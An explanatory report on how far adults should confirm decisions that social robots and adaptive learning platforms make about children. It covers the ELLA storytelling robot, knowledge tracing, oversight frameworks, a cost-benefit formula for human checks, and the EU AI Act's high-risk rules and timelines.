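# Human oversight of social robots and adaptive learning platforms for children

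## What are these systems, and what does the double-check principle ask?

A social robot is a physical machine that interacts with people through speech, gesture or facial expression. An adaptive learning platform is software that estimates what a learner knows and chooses content or help accordingly. Children use both kinds of system, in classrooms and at home. *Ethical Considerations in Designing and Testing Robots for Children in Educational Settings* (Arriaga, Neto and colleagues, 2025) lists language learning, science, physical activity and social skills among the uses of robots in education, where the robot usually acts as a tutor, a fellow learner or a classroom assistant. Some of these tools are also assistive AI, which supports a person in learning, communicating or taking part in social life, often because of a disability. One example is a robot that rehearses everyday social situations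 with an autistic child.

Robots and platforms make many decisions about children. Most matter for only seconds, but a few could affect a child's schooling for years. The problem is to work out which decisions a supervising adult (the parent, teacher, tutor or therapist responsible for checking the system) should confirm before they take effect.

### A session with a social robot

In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a storytelling robot for children aged four to six and placed it in ten children's homes for eight days. Before the robot arrived, parents chose four words their child did not yet know. One four-year-old's list was "imitate", "ordinary", "clumsy" and "massive". Parents also named themes the child liked, such as Rapunzel or trucks. A language model then wrote stories of about 200 words, each using one of the chosen words at least three times, and a second step added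 three questions to each story. The researchers read all the stories and the prepared questions before any child heard them.

The session starts when someone presses a button. The robot plays a wake-up animation, greets the child and asks whether they would like a story. It tells the story with gestures and facial expressions, then asks whether the child liked it, what happened at a certain point, and how the new word might apply to the child's life. After each question it waits up to ten seconds for the child to start talking, and it normally treats 1.5 seconds of silence as the end of the answer. A language model picks a teaching strategy, writes a reply and selects a face and a gesture from a fixed library. Moderation software screens the reply and triggers a new one if it detects unsafe content. A story session took just under six minutes on average.

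Within six minutes, the robot decides when the child has finished speaking, how much help the answer calls for, what to say next and what face to make. These decisions affect only story time, since ELLA does not grade children or refer them to anyone. But it records audio, video and transcripts, and four of the ten children had an autism diagnosis or a speech delay, or were being assessed. A developer could add a feature that uses the transcripts to flag a suspected language delay, which would be a far more serious decision based on the same six minutes of talk.

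### A session on an adaptive learning platform

Now take an invented but typical case, a ten-year-old adding fractions on a school tablet. The platform keeps a running estimate of the probability that the child has the skill. One long-established way to calculate it, Bayesian knowledge tracing, needs only four numbers. Suppose the platform starts at a 40% chance that the child can add fractions, allows a 10% chance that a child who can do it slips, a 20% chance that a child who cannot do it guesses right, and a 15% chance of learning the skill from each exercise. After one correct answer, the estimate becomes

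(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75,

and the allowance for learning lifts it to about 0.79. A second correct answer takes it to 0.95, a common threshold for "mastered", and the platform moves on to the next topic. Had the child got the first exercise wrong, the estimate would have dropped to about 0.22 and easier exercises would probably have followed. The formula gives the same result for a child who does not understand fractions and for one who misread the question.

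The smallest decisions these systems make are which exercise comes next and when to offer a hint. Declaring a skill mastered matters more, because practice then stops. Alerting the teacher is more serious, followed by recommending that the child be placed in a lower group and then flagging a suspected learning disability. Small decisions can also add up, so that a whole term of easier exercises in effect puts a child in a lower track that no teacher chose.

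*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how UK exam grades were set in 2020. The regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades from schools' past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The algorithm was not a learning platform, but it shows how serious an automated decision about pupils can be.

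### In, on, over and out of the loop

Four phrases describe where the adult stands in relation to a decision.

| Position | Meaning | In the story session | In the fractions session |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The adult approves each decision before it takes effect | A parent reads each reply on a phone and releases it | The teacher approves each exercise before the child sees it |
| On the loop | The system acts by itself while the adult watches and can intervene | A parent sits nearby and can interrupt or switch the robot off | The teacher watches a live display and can change an exercise |
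| Over the loop | The adult sets limits in advance and reviews results in aggregate | A parent picks words and themes, then reads a weekly summary | The teacher fixes topics and difficulty, then reviews class results |
| Out of the loop | No adult watches or reviews the decisions | The child uses the robot alone and nobody looks at the records | The child practises at home and nobody sees the results |

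Existing and proposed systems cover most of this range. The robot in *Human-mediated Large Language Models for Robotic Intervention* (2024) practises social situations with autistic children, with an expert in the loop throughout. The expert sees each AI-written situation, question and set of answer options on a screen and presses "yes" before the robot speaks, then judges whether the child answered correctly. In *Co-designing a Social Robot for Newcomer Children's Cultural and Language Learning* (2026), experts imagined an on-the-loop arrangement in which a tutor moves between several children while a robot stays beside one of them.

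ELLA is mostly over the loop. The adults choose the words and read the stories beforehand, but only an automated filter checks the live replies. *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human-AI cocreation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for classroom software. The educator approves the activity and the response rules in advance, automated checks withhold any doubtful draft, and the educator gets an alert if a student's text discloses a risk. The robot in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot* (2019) is the closest to out of the loop. It ran fully autonomously in the homes of autistic children for an average of 41 days, though families could turn it off whenever they wanted. Inria Learning Lab's *Teacher in the Loop* accepts that educators need not oversee an app that children use outside school, provided harm is both unlikely and mild.

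Sources use the terms for human oversight differently, which causes some confusion. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) adds "human-in-command" for the person with ultimate authority over a system.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, which is, in effect, what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the decision depends on the person, who is therefore in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person can at most redirect a process that runs without them. On this account, setting limits in advance and reviewing logs later are both ways of being on the loop, at different times.

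The same adult can also hold different positions for different decisions. In the memory game in *Personalised Robot Behaviour Modelling for Robot-Assisted Therapy* (2022), the therapist starts the game from a tablet, while the robot is meant to choose how many emotion words the child must remember and what feedback to give. Whether the therapist is "in the loop" therefore depends on which decision is being discussed.

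### The double-check principle

The double-check principle requires a supervising adult to confirm a system's consequential decisions about a child before they take effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, the adult is a gate.

"Double-check principle" is a descriptive phrase, not an established doctrine, and it seems to have no founding text. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that AI products and guidelines include advice to double-check for mistakes. That everyday advice is less demanding than the principle, because the output has already reached the user. The closest published idea is probably in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of generative AI for people with cognitive impairment. It describes a mechanism that has caregivers or clinicians confirm, interpret or take over consequential decisions. The study also found that handing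 decisions to others could restrict people who were still able to make some of them. Older children could reasonably object for the same reason.

The rule has three parts, and a system can satisfy one while failing another.

The double-check principle covers only "consequential" decisions, which have to exclude most of what happens in a session. In early trials of ELLA, replies arrived about ten seconds after the child spoke, and children talked over the robot, became frustrated or lost interest. Having a parent approve every sentence would bring that delay back. The autism robot can include a human check because its exercise proceeds one prepared question at a time. The principle best fits decisions such as a placement or a disability flag, which can wait for days without harming the activity. It is harder to apply to decisions that accumulate, like the term of easier exercises, because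 no single step looks worth confirming.

Which adult should confirm depends on what is being checked. ELLA's researchers could tell whether a story was suitable for a four-year-old, but a parent is better placed to judge whether it would upset their own child. The adult must also be able to refuse, because approval isn't confirmation if they have no choice. According to the EDPS, an external advisory group in the Ofqual case could not change how the algorithm was applied.

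People can review an AI system's output before or after it reaches a child. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) checks whether AI-written messages to children are approved before distribution, and separately requires quality monitoring afterwards. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) describe an example of later review at a university in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They followed eight tutors who reviewed anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week. Such review can improve later answers, but it does not meet the double-check principle because the students had already read the answers. The tutors also remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference.

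A delayed check can still count. Baum and Laux treat batch review as a check made before a decision takes effect if the system holds its decisions until the review is complete. For example, a teacher could confirm a week's placement recommendations on Friday afternoon, as long as no child changes group before then.

The obvious weakness of any such check is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Experiments have measured this bias in several professions. Faas and colleagues argue that a check done merely as routine provides no oversight. Workplace incentives can also discourage scrutiny. The law firm DLA Piper points out that a reviewer may have to justify disagreeing with a system more thoroughly than agreeing with it.

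The double-check principle can be compared with the four-eyes rule, under which two people must agree before something happens. In a bank, one employee enters a payment and another authorises it. Both can explain what they did, and both can lose their jobs over it. The double-check principle pairs a person with a machine, so only the person can answer for the result. The adult's judgement may also not be fully independent of the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own.

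The four-eyes rule is therefore stricter. For a disability flag, it might require a teacher and a school psychologist to agree, with the software's output as one piece of evidence. DLA Piper suggests the rule for high-stakes AI decisions, and IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that the EU's AI Act already requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications.

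### Why children are a special case

An adult who receives a wrong decision can sometimes spot it and complain. Children rarely do, and a tendency to believe machines doesn't fully explain why. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* cites findings that children are especially vulnerable to conforming with robots. However, the experiment in *What Thats Not a Chair!* found that children based their trust in a robot on its earlier errors, much as they would with a person, and the paper suggests this may hold from as young as three. Adults can also defer to robots. *Honest machines?* recounts a study in which every adult participant followed a guide robot during an apparent fire.

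The kind of error seems to matter more. A three-year-old can hear a robot call something by the wrong name, but a ten-year-old has no way to see that a platform has wrongly estimated their grasp of fractions at 22%, and would not know whom to tell.

Children are also still developing the abilities that a tool may take over. Arriaga and colleagues warn that relying too much on a robot's guidance might hold back independent learning, critical thinking and decision-making, and that attachment to a robot could turn into emotional dependence. These are mostly concerns rather than findings, since they also report that long-term effects in schools lack systematic evaluation.

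Finally, adults are responsible for decisions about children. *Design Principles and Observable Indicators for AI-Enabled Pedagogical Accompaniment* (2026) keeps teachers, tutors and institutions responsible for educational decisions and requires explicit thresholds for a handoff, a planned moment at which the system passes the child to a person. In *Between Hope and Skepticism*, parents of chronically ill children accepted AI for reminders and alerts but wanted a clinician to make the serious choices. Arriaga and colleagues go further, arguing that robots belong in educational settings only under the supervision of human experts, which a robot in a family's home will seldom have.

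An adult's involvement also matters because it gives the child human contact, which has little to do with catching mistakes. During the ELLA trial, parents' diaries recorded a parent present 42 times. A parent in the room can correct the robot and also talk with the child about the story. A teacher who approves decisions from a screen may catch mistakes well while the child spends the afternoon alone. Adult oversight therefore raises two separate questions: whether the adult's check stops wrong decisions before they reach the child, and whether the tool leaves the child with less human contact than before.

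## How is the right level of human involvement chosen?

Published methods for choosing a level of oversight usually start from risk: the more a wrong decision could hurt a child, the more directly an adult should control that decision. This is sensible, but most of these methods don't consider how much time and effort the adult's check takes or how often the adult gets it wrong.

### The Joint Research Centre's grid

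In 2020 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, published *Emerging technologies and the teaching profession*, by Vuorikari, Punie and Cabrera Giraldez. It includes a grid that sorts decisions made by educational software by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Each combination points to a position for the teacher. The first three examples below come from Inria Learning Lab's account of the grid, and the last is invented.

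| Harm from a wrong decision | Example | Teacher's position |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and probable | Software marks a high-stakes exam or diagnoses a learning disability | In the loop |
| Mild but probable | An adaptive learning platform recommends the next activity | "Over the loop" |
| Mild and improbable | A child uses an educational app outside school | Out of the loop |
| Severe but improbable | A storytelling robot misses a remark that hints at abuse and carries on with the story | Unclear |

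For exams and diagnoses, the software should only make recommendations. The educator then applies what is effectively the double-check principle, reviewing each recommendation with enough information to judge it before deciding whether to carry it out.

The two summaries of the grid differ on harm that is severe but improbable. Inria Learning Lab's wording suggests that serious consequences alone are enough to put the teacher in the loop. INTEF's *Las tecnologías emergentes y la docencia* (2021), a summary from Spain's national institute for educational technology, calls for consulting a person when harm is both severe and highly probable. Neither rule helps much with the robot. A parent can't approve thousands of harmless replies to catch one missed remark, but leaving the robot unwatched is plainly too little oversight. An automatic alert to an adult seems better, but it works only if the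 software notices the remark.

The JRC uses "over the loop" to mean mostly what other writers call "on the loop". Inria Learning Lab describes an educator who keeps an overview of the application's decisions, and INTEF considers it enough that the teacher can step in and change the system's behaviour. In the stricter sense, "over the loop" doesn't require anyone to watch the lesson. If a child misreads one question and then gets exercises that are far too easy, a teacher on the loop might notice within minutes, while a teacher over the loop might find out from Friday's class results.

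Vuorikari and colleagues also wrote eight scenarios set three to five years ahead, and INTEF lists a position for most of them. These positions don't always follow from the grid. In one scenario, a virtual assistant proposes mixed-ability groups and the teacher swaps two pupils before the class comes in. A poor seating plan would do little harm, but the teacher is still in the loop, probably because the check takes seconds and they were planning the lesson anyway.

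Smart hearing aids also work without a human in the loop by default, but in their case because this tends to protect the pupil's privacy. Close supervision can therefore have a drawback for the child too, which the grid's two axes don't cover. INTEF suggests that teachers could supervise the hearing aids once they connect to other classroom devices.

Other scenarios use more than one position for the same product. In one, software detects violent language between pupils and opens a chat with those involved. The teacher is over the loop for the chatbot but in the loop for the bullying incident. For a robot that supports autistic pupils, INTEF lists both positions but does not say which of the robot's decisions belong to each, so the hardest part, assigning them, is left to the school.

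### Molenaar's levels of automation

Inge Molenaar, who studies AI in education, starts with how teacher and machine divide the work. In the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021), she adapts the six levels of automation that the Society of Automotive Engineers defined for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the technology controls | What the teacher monitors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Teacher only | Nothing | Everything | A traditional classroom |
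| 1. Teacher assistance | Nothing, but it supplies materials and information | Everything | A dashboard of pupils' answers |
| 2. Partial automation | Specific tasks | All of the technology's work | Snappet, which selects problems or gives feedback |
| 3. Conditional automation | A broader set of tasks | How the technology functions, ready to take over when alerted | Cognitive Tutor, which selects problems and responds to each step |
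| 4. High automation | All learning within one domain | Nothing, except in special cases | MathSpring, which also guides the choice of goals |
| 5. Full automation | All learning across domains | Nothing | None yet, though Molenaar thought language software from Alelo might develop this way |

At level 2, the teacher hands some tasks to the software but still monitors all of them. Monitoring changes at level 3, where the software has the harder task of recognising when it is no longer working well and alerting the teacher. Molenaar gives the example of a student who progresses more slowly than expected. The software alerts the teacher, who finds out why and helps.

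Molenaar's levels and the JRC's grid can conflict. Molenaar places MathSpring at level 4, where teachers need not monitor it, but under the grid, teachers should keep an overview of software that recommends activities. They differ because Molenaar describes how much a system does on its own, while Vuorikari and colleagues prescribe what an adult should do about possible harm. A platform could run fractions practice at level 4 and still need a teacher's confirmation before it moves a child to a lower group. *Risks assessment of using artificial intelligence in education* treats teacher control and automation as separate dimensions. Nine experts rated the probability of ten risks in relation to both.

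Molenaar doesn't treat full automation (level 5) as the goal. The usual argument for it is based on the benefits of one-to-one tutoring. She recounts Benjamin Bloom's 1984 finding that students with an expert tutor could outperform conventional classes by two standard deviations, which would put the average tutored student above about 98% of the class. Kurt VanLehn later estimated the benefit at about 0.75 standard deviations and found that well-developed tutoring software could match human tutors. Molenaar replies that such success is confined to specific domains, and that education has goals well beyond subject knowledge. Full automation may therefore never be appropriate in schools.

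In 2021 she described level 4 systems as uncommon and limited to part of a curriculum. Generative AI has since made it harder to assign a product to a level, because the same chatbot might help a teacher draft a worksheet and later tutor a pupil unsupervised. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) cover tutoring agents that explain concepts and solve problems step by step. According to the guidelines, with general-purpose AI the work of judging whether a tool suits an educational purpose is shifting from developers to teachers.

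### Oversight by risk and by layer

Kandikatla and Radeljić turn the risk-based approach into a procedure. An organisation describes the use of AI and its possible effects on people, assesses the risk, and then chooses the form of oversight. High- and medium-risk uses need a human in the loop, while low-risk uses need only a human on the loop. Predicting student performance is one of their examples, alongside bank loans and patient scheduling.

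They want oversight to be proportionate because human review causes delay, which can be harmful in an emergency. They also discuss the danger of a "moral crumple zone", where the person beside an opaque system takes the blame for its failures. A teacher who must press "confirm" on a prediction without seeing the evidence for it is in roughly this position. The procedure depends heavily on the risk assessment. If one school rates a prediction as low risk because it only informs teachers, and another rates it high because teachers act on it, the two will supervise the same software differently.

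Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that effective oversight often needs several layers, and they distinguish at least three:

- Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs. A teacher might stop a wrong placement before the child changes group.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system. A developer might find that slow readers keep getting easier maths exercises because the software mistakes reading trouble for weak arithmetic.
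- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. An official might use complaints from families to require changes to the software.

Having more than one layer of oversight helps when the effects of decisions add up over time, such as when a platform gives a pupil easier exercises for a whole term. Someone who compares months of results across many pupils is more likely to notice the pattern than a teacher who approves one exercise at a time.

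Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having an adult present is not enough. The least demanding form of effective oversight is taking over when the system fails. It is harder to detect errors and decide when to override them, and harder still to combine human and machine judgement so that the pair outperforms either alone. The overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. Without that control, people can be responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

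Singapore has moved in a similar direction. In January 2026, the government announced a framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the country's infocommunications and media regulator, advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit the human oversight regularly. The audit is a useful addition because, even if a school uses a grid to decide that a teacher should be in the loop, someone still has to find out whether the teacher's reviews change anything.

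### What probability and severity leave out

Irreversibility is now one of IMDA's grounds for human approval, but the 2020 PDPC framework that Vuorikari and colleagues drew on mentioned it only in a footnote. The footnote also mentions whether harm is physical or intangible, whether the person can obtain recourse, and whether it is feasible to involve a human.

How much human involvement a decision needs depends partly on how easily it can be reversed. The next exercise can make up for a poorly chosen one. A school can move a child back from the wrong group, but the child may have missed several topics by then. A mistaken disability flag could be harder to undo if it stays in the child's records and shapes what later teachers expect. Children also have weaker recourse because they rarely complain.

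The time available often determines which forms of human involvement are possible. ELLA, the storytelling robot, can't keep a child waiting while a parent approves each reply. PDPC cites high-speed financial trading as a case where keeping a human in the loop would be unfeasible. When a decision can't wait, adults have to set limits beforehand, watch and interrupt, or review the results later. If a decision could cause severe harm and there is no time for a person to check it, it may be one the system shouldn't make.

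Age and vulnerability can change both the probability and the severity of harm. The robot ELLA could interrupt a child with a speech delay more often than other children, because that child may pause for longer than ELLA normally waits. A single risk rating for the product would hide this difference. The European Commission suggests that teachers ask whether they can verify that a tool takes pupils' age and comprehension into account. It also asks whether the school has made sure the tool was tested for bias across groups of learners.

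The number of decisions matters too. In another of the scenarios INTEF summarises, an automated assistant has answered 227 of the 237 questions in an online class forum and left ten for the teacher. The assistant answers routine questions with 97% certainty. If that meant 97% of its answers were right, about seven of the 227 would be wrong, and the teacher would have to read all 227 to be sure of finding them.

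Adaptive practice produces decisions much faster than placement does. If 28 pupils each do 20 exercises in a lesson, spending half a minute checking the platform's choice of each exercise would take 280 minutes, far longer than the lesson. Spending ten minutes checking one placement recommendation per pupil would also take 280 minutes, but only once a term. Even this competes with other work. In the OECD survey that INTEF cites, secondary teachers spent only 44% of their working hours teaching and the rest on tasks such as planning, marking and talking to parents.

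### When a check is worth its cost

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. If the system has a chance p of being wrong and an error does harm H, the expected harm without a check is p·H. An adult who catches a share d of the errors prevents p·d·H of that harm.

The check also has two costs. It takes time and attention, c. And when the system is right, which happens with probability 1−p, the adult may overturn its decision anyway, with chance f and resulting loss L. The check is therefore worth making when

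p·d·H > c + (1−p)·f·L.

Choosing the level of human involvement is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) also treats where to place human approval as a question of economics.

These illustrative numbers don't come from any study. Harm and checking time are both measured in minutes of lost learning. The system is wrong 10% of the time (p = 0.10), and the adult catches half of its errors (d = 0.5). When the system chooses the next exercise, an error or a mistaken override wastes two minutes, and the check takes half a minute. When it chooses a placement, either mistake loses 3,000 minutes, about a twelve-week term of daily 50-minute lessons, and the check takes ten minutes.

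| Decision | Right decisions the adult overturns (f) | Harm prevented | Cost of the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next exercise | 5% | 0.10 | 0.59 | Not worth checking |
| Placement | 5% | 150 | 145 | Barely worth checking |
| Placement | 10% | 150 | 280 | The check does harm |

The exercise result is unsurprising, since the adult spends half a minute to prevent an average of six seconds of harm. The placement result is harder to reconcile with the double-check principle. The principle covers consequential decisions such as placement, yet a modest rise in mistaken overrides is enough to make the check harmful.

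Higher stakes don't solve this problem. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and the check takes little time, H and L cancel out, and the check helps only if d/f is greater than (1−p)/p. When the system is wrong 10% of the time, the adult must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The adult in the second row is ten times as likely, which is just enough, but the adult in the third row is only five times as likely. If the system were wrong only 2% of the time, the ratio would have to be above 49. A useful check is therefore harder to provide as the software improves, even though each remaining error is as harmful as before.

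The same formula covers automation bias. An adult who approves everything has d = 0 and f = 0, so the check prevents nothing and still incurs c. Telling that adult to be more suspicious may raise both d and f, which helps only if d rises enough compared with f. Estimating d and f would require measurements of real reviewers, and Gaube and colleagues note that human overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own.

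A school could get more benefit from adult checks by limiting them to the placements most likely to be wrong. Suppose the platform can identify the fifth of its placements with the lowest confidence, and that 30% of those are wrong compared with 5% of the rest, so the average error rate is still 10%. Even with an adult who overturns 10% of right decisions, checking the low-confidence placements would prevent 450 minutes of harm but lose 220 minutes. Checking the others would prevent 75 minutes of harm but lose 295. PDPC suggests that AI systems can report confidence scores for their predictions, which would make selective checking possible. However, no adult would then check the mistakes made with high confidence, and a platform's confidence may be just as high for a child who misread the questions as for one who doesn't understand fractions.

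The adult's options also matter, and "confirm" and "reject" are probably too few for a decision like this. A teacher who doubts a placement could give the child a short test before deciding, instead of rejecting the recommendation. If this cut the loss from a mistaken objection to 300 minutes and left the other numbers unchanged, the time lost to the check in the third row would fall from 280 minutes to 37. The check would then be clearly worthwhile, even though the teacher would be no more accurate.

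The formula leaves out some benefits of checking. A teacher who reviews a placement may learn something about the child, and the family has a person who can explain the decision to them. These benefits are good reasons to involve a teacher even when the calculated result is close, but weaker reasons to accept a procedure that regularly makes placements worse.

### Can harms to children share one scale?

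One objection is that harms to children can't all be converted into minutes of lost learning. A wrong placement may humiliate a child as well as slow them down. A mistaken disability flag may lower a teacher's expectations, and a missed disability may leave a child without support for years. Harms to privacy and friendship are even harder to convert. A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Two minutes lost by each of 1,500 pupils adds up to the same total as 3,000 minutes lost by one child, but few parents would see these as equivalent.

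Any rule about what to check already ranks some harms above others. A school that requires a person to confirm placements but not exercises has decided that placement errors matter more. A teacher with one free hour who reads safety alerts before placement recommendations is also ranking harms. The JRC's grid involves a ranking too, because someone has to decide which harms count as "severe". PDPC accepts that the definition of harm depends on context, and contrasts a hospital's wrong diagnosis with a clothing shop's wrong recommendation.

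This reply seems right about ranking harms, but a ranking doesn't show that they can be measured on a single numerical scale. People can agree that a missed sign of abuse is worse than a wasted lesson without agreeing on how many wasted lessons would be equally bad. A school might also refuse to trade off some harms at all, for example by sending every suspected disclosure of abuse to an adult, however much staff time this takes. It would still need to decide how strong the suspicion must be.

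The objection is also weaker in some cases than in others. In the placement example, with f at 10%, the check would still do harm even if both kinds of mistake were ten times worse than 3,000 minutes, because both sides of the inequality would grow almost equally. The result depends mainly on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If wrongly moving a child counts as more than about 5,600 minutes, while wrongly blocking a move still counts as 3,000, the check becomes worthwhile. Teachers can reasonably argue about that comparison, since both mistakes leave a child in the wrong group.

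Mistakes are harder to weigh when a system flags a possible disability, because they harm the child in different ways. A wrong flag risks stigma and lowered expectations, while a missed disability risks years without help. These harms can't be compared by counting minutes of lost learning. A school could say which mistake it considers worse and why, so that parents at least have something definite to dispute.

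## What do law and official guidance require?

None of the main laws or official guidelines in Europe and the United States requires an adult to confirm every consequential decision about a child. The closest is a European data-protection rule that has applied since 2018 and covers decisions software makes alone. The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to oversee certain educational systems, but not that they approve each decision. American rules on children's AI companions and toys mostly concern data, disclosure and crisis referrals.

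### Which educational uses are high-risk?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few practices outright, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and leaves most others with light duties or none. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. A system can be part of a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device, or it can serve a purpose that the Act lists in Annex III. Four of those purposes are educational:

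- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- monitoring students for cheating and other prohibited behaviour during tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of high-risk software: tools that grade work towards a final mark, recommend a beginner, intermediate or advanced class for new students, or recommend placements for pupils with special educational needs. Adaptive learning platforms that adjust the difficulty of material are not high-risk. "Learning companions" that change the pace or format for autistic or dyslexic pupils are also not high-risk, provided their makers don't intend them for grading or assessment.

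The draft distinguishes summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps students improve while they are learning. Only evaluation that counts towards a final result makes a system high-risk.

A court might not accept that distinction. Annex III covers the evaluation of learning outcomes even when those outcomes are "used to steer" learning (quoted in Limante's 2026 slides on AI in education), and an adaptive platform arguably steers learning with every exercise it chooses. The draft also treats choosing a student's next "training module" as assessing a level of education, but it doesn't explain how a module differs from a long run of exercises, and a term of easier exercises could arguably count as either.

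The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national authorities are likely to follow the Commission. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

Software that flags a suspected disability is also hard to classify. The Commission's example concerns software that recommends programmes for pupils already known to have special educational needs. Software that only flags possible dyslexia to a teacher looks more like the progress reports that the draft does not treat as high-risk. But if the school uses the flag to decide what support or class the child gets, the case for high-risk status is much stronger.

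The Act works from a list of purposes, so its results can differ from those of the JRC's grid of probability and severity. The draft leaves software that alerts staff to bullying in corridors outside the educational list, even though a false accusation could seriously harm a child. Such software may still be high-risk if it identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Learning apps that children choose to use outside school are normally not high-risk unless they lead to a recognised certificate.

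Under the draft, adding a human check doesn't change a system's category, so a placement tool stays in the high-risk group even if a teacher approves its recommendations. This seems right, because such approval may catch few mistakes. The rule also means that companies can't use the double-check principle to avoid the Act's other duties.

### The exception in Article 6(3)

Some systems on the Annex III list can avoid high-risk status because they have little influence on the decision. Article 6(3) gives four grounds, and a system needs to meet only one of them:

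- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as averaging marks that teachers have already given.
- It improves the result of work a person has finished, for example by pointing out ambiguous wording in an exam.
- It looks for patterns or anomalies in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusually low grades, and a person reviews what it finds.
- It does preparatory work, such as suggesting questions a teacher could use to judge whether a student is ready for a course.

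The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their performance or behaviour. A tool that uses a pupil's results to recommend a group almost certainly does this. The Commission also assesses connected components together. If a platform uses its running estimate of a child's skill to recommend a placement, its maker can't claim that the two are separate, harmless products.

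In one of the Commission's examples, an exam supervisor notices a student behaving suspiciously, then uses AI to test that suspicion before deciding whether to investigate. The draft places this system within the exception because the supervisor formed a judgement first.

Makers judge for themselves whether the exception applies. They must document this assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can request the assessment, and a school could reasonably ask to see it too.

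### What must makers and schools do?

Article 14 of the Act concerns the design of high-risk systems. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires makers to enable the people overseeing a system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
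- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The list sets out what a person must be able to do, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a school could satisfy it by putting a teacher either in the loop or on the loop for changes of maths group. An authority might decide that special-education placements are serious enough to need prior approval, but that would be a judgement about a particular system.

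The duty concerning automation bias is also fairly weak. A teacher can know all about the bias and still accept every recommendation.

Article 26 requires whoever uses the system, usually the school, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* argues that authority is the condition most often missing, because someone whose manager reviews each override as an exception doesn't really have it. A teacher who must write to the head every time they reject a placement would be in that position.

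Article 26 also requires schools to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the maker. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, and Article 86 adds a right to an explanation when such a decision significantly affects someone. Article 26 does not generally require a person to confirm the system's outputs.

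Parents have none of these duties, because the Act doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a family uses a robot at home, the law regulates the manufacturer but leaves supervision to the parents.

The Act requires a double check in one case, remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya justifies this requirement by the significant consequences of a wrong match.

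A wrong special-education placement can also have significant consequences, but the Act doesn't require even one person to confirm a placement. Article 9 does require makers of high-risk systems to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18, but that assessment doesn't involve checking decisions about individual children.

### When do the duties apply?

The high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in case that took too long.

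The outcome was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It sets two fixed dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a purpose listed in Annex III, which includes education
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device.

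The recitals attribute the delay to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension, since the new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished.

Older products will have even longer to comply. If a company lawfully sells a placement tool for the first time in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include those for many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Some pupils could therefore spend most of their primary schooling using a placement tool before Article 14 applies to it.

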